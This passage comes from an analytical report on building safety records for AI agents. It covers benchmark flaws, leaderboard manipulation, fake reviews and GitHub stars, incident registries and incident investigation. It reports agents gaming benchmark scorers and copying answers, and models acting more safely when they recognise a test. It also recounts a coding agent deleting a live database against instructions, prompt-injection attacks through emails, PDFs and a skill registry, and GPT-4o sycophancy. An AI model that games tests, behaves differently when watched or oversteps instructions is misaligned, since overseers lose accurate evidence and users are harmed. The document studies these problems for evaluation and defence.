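The checklist seems most useful before a benchmark is released. Zhu and colleagues used it to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, and found that its scorer had counted some failed attacks as successes. The fixes reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

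### High scores without doing the tasks

Zhu and colleagues looked for honest mistakes and shortcuts by hand. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that automatically looks for ways to cheat on benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, search it for flaws, and try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent's cheating program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

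BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which has several unrelated kinds of task, and there it could exploit only some of them. The flaws fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the marking.
- The agent can find the answers.
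- The scorer runs code or data supplied by the agent.
- Text written by the agent can influence a language model that acts as judge.
- The scorer looks for certain words or patterns that can appear in wrong answers.
- The scorer checks something easier than the task itself.
- The scorer trusts reports that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Many of the 219 flaws affected only one task, but a single failure to separate the agent from the scorer could expose every task.

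Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but another run of BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10 per cent on all four, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no more exploits on those two, but someone else still might. Small patches could not fix the other six benchmarks, which had problems in their basic design, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

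These results show that agents could have cheated, but not that published scores came from cheating, because the researchers built BenchJack to cheat. Separate evidence shows that some models also cheat in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues cite a report that a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by copying human fixes from the projects' histories. They also cite the testing organisation METR, which saw two models exploit the scoring in more than 30 per cent of evaluation runs. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on another benchmark in which agents had found the answers online. Agents therefore sometimes cheat without being asked to, but how often they do so varies a lot, and the only way to tell whether an agent cheated in a particular run is to check that run's logs.

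All ten benchmarks measured capability. A safety benchmark that uses the same kind of software to score agents probably has similar weaknesses. Cheating on it would be more worrying because an agent that alters its own test report has already acted unsafely, even if it gets a perfect score.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-checked problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three of them checking each one independently, and chose 500. The benchmark became a standard measure of AI progress in programming, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and advised other developers to do the same.

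OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tests. Engineers re-examined 138 difficult problems, which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, though the others may contain faults too. Wang and colleagues describe this audit as finding tests that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI's complaint was that the tests rejected correct ones.

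The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the test material. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human fix or specific wording from the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

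Bad tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. Nobody can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because contamination may help one model more than another. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it instead. BenchJack later got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Pro too, although the repairs to that benchmark were among those that worked.

### Publishing the best of several variants

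Even a well-made benchmark gives misleading results if developers can take it many times and publish only their best score. Suppose ten versions of an agent each have a true pass rate of 80 per cent, and a developer tests each on 400 tasks. By chance, each score will typically be off by about two percentage points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The best of the ten scores will be about 83 per cent on average.

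In practice, some variants are better than others, so the last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that the variants' true pass rates also vary around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Variants tested | Best score if all are equally good | Best score if quality varies | True pass rate of that variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
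| 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| 27 | 84.0% | 85.7% | 82.8% |

If the variants differ in quality, half the gain is real, because testing helps the developer find a better agent. The other half is luck and would disappear if someone retested the chosen variant on new tasks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 and could choose which to publish. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

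*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by picking the best of several scores.

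The operators had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested gains of up to 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning a vote against an equally strong model from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. It added that the gain fades as new votes arrive, and that any developer may test several variants.

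Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied that the operators had avoided the main issue, which was that companies could submit dozens of models and keep the worse scores secret. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows this, though it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. The new votes remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried. The problem could be worse in a safety record, where a benchmark score may stand for a year without new data to correct it.

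A published score may belong to a different model from the one released. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement by Arena's operators that Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena now removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested before release.

### Rigging the votes

Arena hides models' names so that voters can't favour one. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its answers more than 95 per cent of the time. In a simulation using past votes, 696 dishonest votes moved the second-ranked model into first place. The attacker would have needed about 45,000 interactions to cast them, because the site picks each pair of models at random and most pairs would not include the chosen model.

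*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank with fewer votes. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the rank of the model being promoted. Using these votes as well raised a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, again in a simulation.

Both groups warned the operators before publishing. Arena already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users. It was also adding logins and further checks. In January 2025 it knew of no real attempts at manipulation. Its defences make rigging much more expensive than it is on ERC-8004, but they depend on a central operator. Arena's voters also choose the answer they like better, which may not be the safer one.

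### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when a prompt resembles a test, so its score may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 can reveal the problem, and it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing all of them (0.99 to the power of 100). If it recognised none, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be less than one in 20,000.

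The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and looked for signs that they suspected a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report no sabotage by any of the models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

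A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines the internal activity of six open models. The researchers could use this activity to distinguish benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance in every model, but at least 93.9 per cent of the models' responses contained no sign of awareness. What the models wrote was almost unrelated to the internal signal. The researchers also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

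Benchmark prompts usually look different from ordinary ones, so some of these models may be recognising a style rather than a test. When Nayan and colleagues controlled for format, several models that had seemed good at detecting tests did no better than guessing. This makes claims about test awareness less convincing, but the safety scores are still in doubt, because a model that is more careful whenever a prompt looks like an exam question will score too well whether or not it recognises the test.

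It is harder to show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess their response lowered compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points. But telling them the situation was real lowered it slightly more, so both statements may have just made the models more cautious. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and saw more misbehaviour.

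More realistic tests help to some extent. Souly and colleagues imitated a real coding tool so closely that models could barely distinguish the tests from real use on ordinary tasks. The models still recognised the sabotage tests more often, perhaps because few people ask an AI to do such work. Tests of rare and dangerous situations are therefore likely to remain the easiest to recognise.

### Comparing the remedies

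**Hidden tasks** make it harder to train on the answers. OpenAI favours having experts write new tasks privately, but says this takes a lot of resources. Tasks may not stay hidden for long, because a developer that runs its own model can see every prompt a tester sends. Outsiders also can't check hidden tasks for faults like those in τ-bench. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when evaluators conceal parts of their process. An independent auditor could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

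**Third-party runs** stop developers from choosing their best attempt, provided the tester publishes every result. They also make comparisons fairer. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested at least four of the models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. Independent testers can still make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their τ-bench runs when they discovered that the benchmark's official scaffold contained some of the test examples, and they had to discard those results.

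**Published logs** are the best way to find cheating and to see which failures were dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and found both the copied answers and the misused credit cards. Such searches can miss things, and Wang and colleagues consider them too unreliable to replace secure benchmarks. Publishing full logs also reveals the tasks, so a custodian could first publish only a hash of the logs, let auditors read them, and release them in full once the tasks are retired.

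**Expiry dates** stop old scores from looking current. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after only 18 months, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A fixed date can be too late, so events such as a change to the agent, the discovery of a serious flaw, or a new scorer should also make a score expire. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a scorer change in October 2026, when the site replaced rules that had sometimes counted an agent's correct commands as failures.

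Benchmark runs by third parties, with logs open to auditors, seem the best starting point for a safety record because they address both selective reporting and cheating. Hidden tasks are worth adding where someone independent can check them. None of these measures prevents a model from recognising that it is being tested, so a good score still needs supporting evidence of how the agent behaves in real use.

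### What a benchmark entry should contain

The invoice agent's page listed only "94 per cent on a safety benchmark". A usable entry would contain the following fields.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact version, underlying model, prompt, tools and permissions, and whether customers can get the same configuration |
| Benchmark | Name and version, what it is meant to measure, number of tasks, any tasks left out, and whether the tasks or answers are public |
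| Harness and scorer | Versions of both, the judge model if there is one, and how often its verdicts match those of human experts |
| Run | Dates, scaffold, reasoning setting, attempts per task, how the attempts were combined, and cost |
| Results | Separate counts of successes, harmless failures, refusals and harmful actions, with a margin of error and the score of an agent that does nothing |
| Selection | Every variant and run, including unpublished ones, and whether the developer registered the test in advance |
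| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and any ties to the developer |
| Logs | Where they are, who may read them, and whether anyone has checked them for cheating |
| Test recognition | How often the agent mentioned being tested, and whether its behaviour changed in more realistic tests |
| Validity | Known flaws in the benchmark, an expiry date, and the events that would end the score's validity sooner |

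Some of this could follow the practice of *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for scientific agents. It labels each submission by whether the agent used the standard tools, and calculates costs from a fixed price list so that later price changes don't distort comparisons.

The selection field is the hardest to verify, because the developer may be the only one who knows how many variants it tried. The custodian should mark which fields come from the developer alone and which someone else has checked. If the developer leaves the number of variants blank, readers should treat the score as the best result from an unknown number of variants.

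## What user ratings and incident reports show

Benchmarks cover only the situations testers think of. Customers and bystanders see what an agent does in real use, and a safety record can include their experience as ratings, download counts or incident reports. Ratings and download counts are easier to fake than incident reports. But incident reports cover only the failures somebody noticed and chose to publish.

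### Bought reviews on Amazon

Amazon sellers recruit fake reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also pays a commission, which averages $6.24. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings and sales on Amazon.

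Few of these products looked suspicious. They averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and half had been on sale for more than five months. Once the recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose by about 0.11 stars. The increase in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but sales stayed higher for longer.

Sellers often cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the rise in sales could have had other causes. A purge by Amazon in March 2020 helped to separate them. Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews that month, so 74 products whose sellers had started buying reviews around then got little benefit from them. Their sales rank, where 1 is the best seller, worsened by about 22 per cent. The other products' rank improved by about 16 per cent, which put it 31 per cent lower than it would have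 been if they had followed the 74. (The paper gives 45.5 per cent, which is the same gap measured from the other side.)

After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, their products' average ratings fell below where they had started. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the recruiting began, one-star reviews made up more than 20 per cent of new reviews two months after it ended. These ratings are evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews might do little harm because good new products could use them to get noticed.

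Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, but the average deleted review had been up for more than 100 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers had finished long before the clean-up. Proof of purchase would not have caught the fakes, because Amazon had labelled 98 per cent of the deleted reviews as verified purchases, compared with 96 per cent of those it kept. A safety record that labels ratings with proof of payment, as researchers have proposed for ERC-8004, is likely to receive fake ratings that carry the label too.

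He and colleagues also calculate how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. If λ is the share of the price left after production costs, and Amazon takes 8 per cent, the number is

Q = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

The seller of a $25 product that costs $20 to make needs about 8.1 extra sales to cover the cost of one fake review. If a shoddier product sells for the same price but costs $15 to make, its seller needs only 2.4, so fake reviews are a better investment for the worse product. Supplying an agent to one more customer costs little, so if its developer keeps 90 per cent of the price and pays similar fees, one extra sale covers about three fake reviews.

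Fake negative reviews are expensive on Amazon because the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price and gets no refund. An attacker avoids this expense if the rival's agent is free to try.

Shoppers seem unable to protect themselves from fake reviews. In a 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li report that Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at telling which products had them. They estimate that shoppers lose an average of about $0.24 per purchase, or 1 per cent of the median price. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* describes an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK each chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues cite its estimate of a much larger loss, 12 cents per dollar spent. The experiment measured only the harm from choosing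 worse products, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' model also includes the benefit to shoppers when honest sellers cut prices to compete.

We can't infer much about agents from either figure. Someone who buys a disappointing humidifier usually loses at most the purchase price, but an agent with access to a user's bank account can lose far more of the user's money than the subscription fee.

The custodian's income can also affect how well it polices reviews. The 2024 draft found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated fake reviews. The later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that a platform's incentive to police them is still limited. A custodian that earns a commission on each agent sold would probably have a similar conflict of interest.

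### Stars and download counts

Users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can star a project, and many people choose software by its number of stars. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within the same 30 days.

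Sellers of stars also star popular projects that have not paid them, apparently as camouflage. To avoid blaming those projects, the researchers flagged only projects with a sudden spike, meaning a month with more than 50 suspected fake stars that made up over half of that month's total and more than 10 per cent of all the project's stars. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars overall and 18,617 projects that met these criteria. In July 2024, the peak month, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

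The method found 81 per cent of the projects in a known malware campaign. GitHub had deleted 90 per cent of the projects the method flagged, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. But even if the method were right 99 per cent of the time, it would wrongly accuse about 180 projects, so the researchers named only those that were obviously malicious. A custodian could investigate such a pattern before putting it on the agent's public page.

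Buying stars did little to help projects that wanted lasting users. A 1 per cent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars, and with slightly fewer from the third month on. These are correlations, and they might partly reflect careless developers who both buy stars and neglect their projects. But most of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, and many were probably malware posing as pirated software or game cheats, whose makers needed to look popular for only a week.

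Add-ons for agents have the same weakness. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent, and ClawHub is the public registry where anyone can publish add-ons, called "skills", for it. ClawHub ranks skills with more downloads higher in its search results. It limited how often one user or internet address could add to the download count, but its programmers left open another function that raised the count without any checks.

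*Hijacking trust* describes how the security company Silverfort tested this flaw in March 2026. Its researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with hidden code that sent them each user's name and network domain. They then faked more than 20,000 downloads, which took the skill to first place in its category within minutes. Over the next six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited its high score, which the fake downloads had raised. ClawHub's team fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it.

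Silverfort sells security products and does not report how often the skill would have run without the fake downloads. The technology news site The Stack reports that another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had also pushed a harmless backdoor to the top of the download chart, when the agent was still called Clawdbot. Developers in seven countries downloaded it. Both cases were tests, so they show that the attack works but not how often criminals use it. They also suggest that letting an agent choose its own tools removes little of the risk, since an agent can rely on a download count as readily as a person does.

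### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

A custodian could give less weight to raters who only ever support their own side. The social network X does something like this with Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write for other people's posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In a simple vote, the larger political camp would always win, so X looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for predicting how rater u will rate note n:

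r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.

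The software infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on i_n than on the viewpoint terms, so the software attributes support for a note to shared viewpoint where it can. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and marks it as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

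Suppose a safety record used this method for comments about an agent. Of 100 equally lenient raters, 90 like the developer (f_u = 1) and ten distrust it (f_u = −1), and μ is 0.3. Comment A praises the developer's response to a leak, and all 90 supporters but none of the ten critics find it helpful. Comment B explains how to avoid the leak, and 80 per cent of each group find it helpful. Comment A has the higher simple average, at 0.9 against 0.8.

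For A, the formula gives 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the supporters and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the critics. Therefore f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.2, so A stays unpublished. B's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.5, which is enough for publication. The penalty lowers both values slightly but doesn't change the outcome.

The penalty matters more when there are few raters. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it has the same effect as starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With k real ratings, a note whose i_n would otherwise be x gets roughly

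i_n = kx / (k + 9)

Comment B would therefore need 36 ratings, and even a comment that every rater found helpful would need 12. A report about a flaw in an obscure accounting agent might never get ratings from 12 people who understand it.

Agreement is also a poor test of technical claims, because people on both sides can misunderstand how an agent works and agree on a wrong explanation. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's version places viewpoints on only one scale, to avoid reading too much into limited data. If that scale separated security researchers from other users, a correct report that only the researchers understood would look partisan.

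Attackers can also build up two groups of accounts, one that votes with the supporters and one that votes with the critics, and then have both endorse the same false report. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's additional defences, which include looking for groups of accounts that rate the same notes and waiting for more ratings before publishing a note.

The method seems better suited to advice and summaries than to reports of flaws. If someone claims that an agent obeys text hidden in a PDF, the custodian can ask a tester to check by sending the agent the PDF.

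### The Agent Incident Registry

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect AI failures of all kinds, mostly from news reports. They don't consistently record what matters most about agents, such as which tools an agent could use or whether it acted without approval. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue that tries to record these details. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records, the press and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

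Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team marked 30 of the 487 records as medium confidence because only second-hand reporting was available, and excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they had no usable source. The quotations show that somebody made each claim, but the team did not reproduce the events. Each record has a permanent number on the public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, where anyone can submit a source.

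The registry marks harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. That doesn't count, because no source documented harm to a customer. The distinction matters a great deal for the totals:

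| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that came out through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues excluded records in which the system was not generative AI or the agent did not act. Of the remaining 336 records, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. This figure depends heavily on who publishes, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent failure hurts someone.

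The ten websites that supplied the most records accounted for 170 of the 336, and only 14 of those 170 involved realised harm. Among the remaining 166 records, 67 (40 per cent) did. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site would raise the overall share of records with realised harm from 24 to 31 per cent, so the share depends partly on who publishes records, as well as on how agents behave.

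The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the main records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the records about assistants come from researchers who reported flaws, while most of those about autonomous agents come from real failures and attacks. In the full catalogue, adjusted so that every group has the same mix of sources, the shares were 42 and 45 per cent.

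The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in the subject. One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so nobody knows how often two independent reviewers would have agreed. In September 2026, a correction process independent of the company was planned but not yet running, which matters to developers who dispute their records.

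Even so, the registry is useful for finding failures that benchmarks miss. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something without being told to, and a perfect score on InjecAgent would not rule these out.

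### Why equal counts can hide different risks

Suppose a catalogue lists six incidents for each of two agents. Agent A helps hobbyists with their home computers, and its users rarely report problems. Agent B works in hospitals, whose contracts require them to publish most failures. The catalogue would contain only the first row of this table:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the catalogue | 6 | 6 |
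| Tasks completed | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Listed incidents per million tasks | 2 | 20 |
| Share of incidents that become public | 2% | 80% |
| Actual incidents | 300 | 7.5 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 100 | 25 |

Agents A and B have the same number of listed incidents. B's listed incident rate per task is ten times A's, but after adjusting for unreported incidents, A's rate is four times B's. A custodian that published only listed incidents per million tasks would therefore steer buyers to A, the more dangerous agent, and penalise B because its customers report a larger share of incidents.

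Even if every incident became public, an agent with six incidents could easily, because of chance, have an underlying rate anywhere from about a third of what that count suggests to a little more than double it. Incidents also differ in size, but the registry gives one record to a campaign that hit thousands of people and one to a single lost file. For these reasons, Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't support rankings of developers.

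Developers could supply the number of tasks for each version of their agents, though someone would have to check that they counted the same way. The share of incidents that become public is harder to measure. An auditor could examine a random sample of an agent's logs, but serious incidents are rare. If 10,000 randomly chosen tasks contained no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 per million, so the auditor couldn't tell A from B. Sampling would work better for frequent, minor failures.

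### Sending one report to several recipients

Many incidents and flaws never reach any catalogue, partly because it is hard to know where to report them. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems before building FLARE-AI. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and the number of required fields ranged from four to 20.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
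|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No |
| CERT, a US centre that coordinates security fixes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
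| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A short form brings in more reports, but it may leave out details developers need to reproduce the problem. An employee who sees an agent leak a client's data may be unwilling to give their name. However, the custodian cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and a competitor can use anonymity to file false reports.

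FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and shows which authorities to contact, since even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear.

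Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a PDF can make the invoice agent send money to the wrong account. She fills in one FLARE-AI form, naming the agent and its underlying model. FLARE-AI turns her answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients: the company that sells the agent, the model's developer, a coordinator such as CERT, and an incident database. She chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI sends them the report through their software interfaces or by email, without keeping a copy. She can also download the report and send it herself.

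This would help with flaws that affect several products, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. It would also make more work for whoever keeps a safety record. If four recipients each publish the researcher's report, the record keeper could mistakenly count one flaw as four. Almost a fifth of the Agent Incident Registry's candidates were duplicates of this kind, and people had to review each proposed match. A shared identifier on every copy would make that much easier.

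A custodian should also withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has had time to fix it, because attackers could use them. To do this, the custodian needs to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, but only CERT's and Google's forms asked. FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. The designers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

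### What investigators need

A public report usually describes what happened without establishing why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent uses information. It may overlook or misinterpret something, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. "Cognitive" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

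If the invoice agent paid the wrong account, all of these could have contributed. A fraudster may have sent an email with new bank details, a filter may have failed to flag it, and the agent may have treated the email as an instruction from its user. The remedy depends on which of these happened, and the bank statement looks the same in each case. To tell them apart, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

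- Activity logs, with the user's request, everything the agent read, any reasoning it wrote down, and each action it took. The software around the model needs its own logs, because the failure may have happened there.
- System documents and access, including the exact version, a history of recent changes and, in serious cases, a way to run the same version again.
- Information about the tools: what the agent could do with them, whose account it used, what the tools returned, and any errors.

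Public accounts often leave out the details needed to understand a failure. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised this and followed them anyway. They would have needed the logs and reasoning to find out, and details of Microsoft's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't report whether a safeguard worked.

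Investigators can't fully rely on a model's written reasoning, even when they can get it, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Logs also contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that public reports include only redacted extracts and that developers keep the full logs for investigators who ask.

Developers may delete the logs before anyone reports an incident. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. A firm that finds a misdirected payment in its quarterly accounts could therefore report it after the logs are gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for riskier uses, such as financial decisions and online purchases, even when nobody has reported a problem. A custodian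 could also tell the developer to preserve the logs as soon as a report arrives, before anyone has decided whether the report is true.

### When developers report on themselves

Developers already have most of this evidence, so they can explain things that outsiders could not discover. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, for example, only OpenAI knew what it had changed. The company suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Other developers can learn from this to test their changes together as well as one by one.

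Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account, since they could not retrain the model with and without each change. A developer also decides how far to look for causes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, xAI attributed this to a change to Grok's standing instructions that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. This identifies the technical cause, but an investigator would also want to know how the change got past review.

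In both cases, the public saw the behaviour before the company explained it. Developers can more easily hide incidents that only they can see. Ezell and colleagues also warn that developers may not use the best methods for finding the causes of incidents.

A safety record should therefore accept developers' reports but label them as coming from developers. Each report should state how the developer found the incident, which logs it searched and over what period, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence. If reports omitted the search period, a developer that looks harder for incidents would seem less safe than one that doesn't.

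## Expert scorecards of developers and their agents

Few buyers have time to read a developer's safety policies, test reports and accounts of its own failures, but experts who compile scorecards can do this reading for them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents without grading them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies on how responsibly they handle AI risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models.

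### How a scorecard is made

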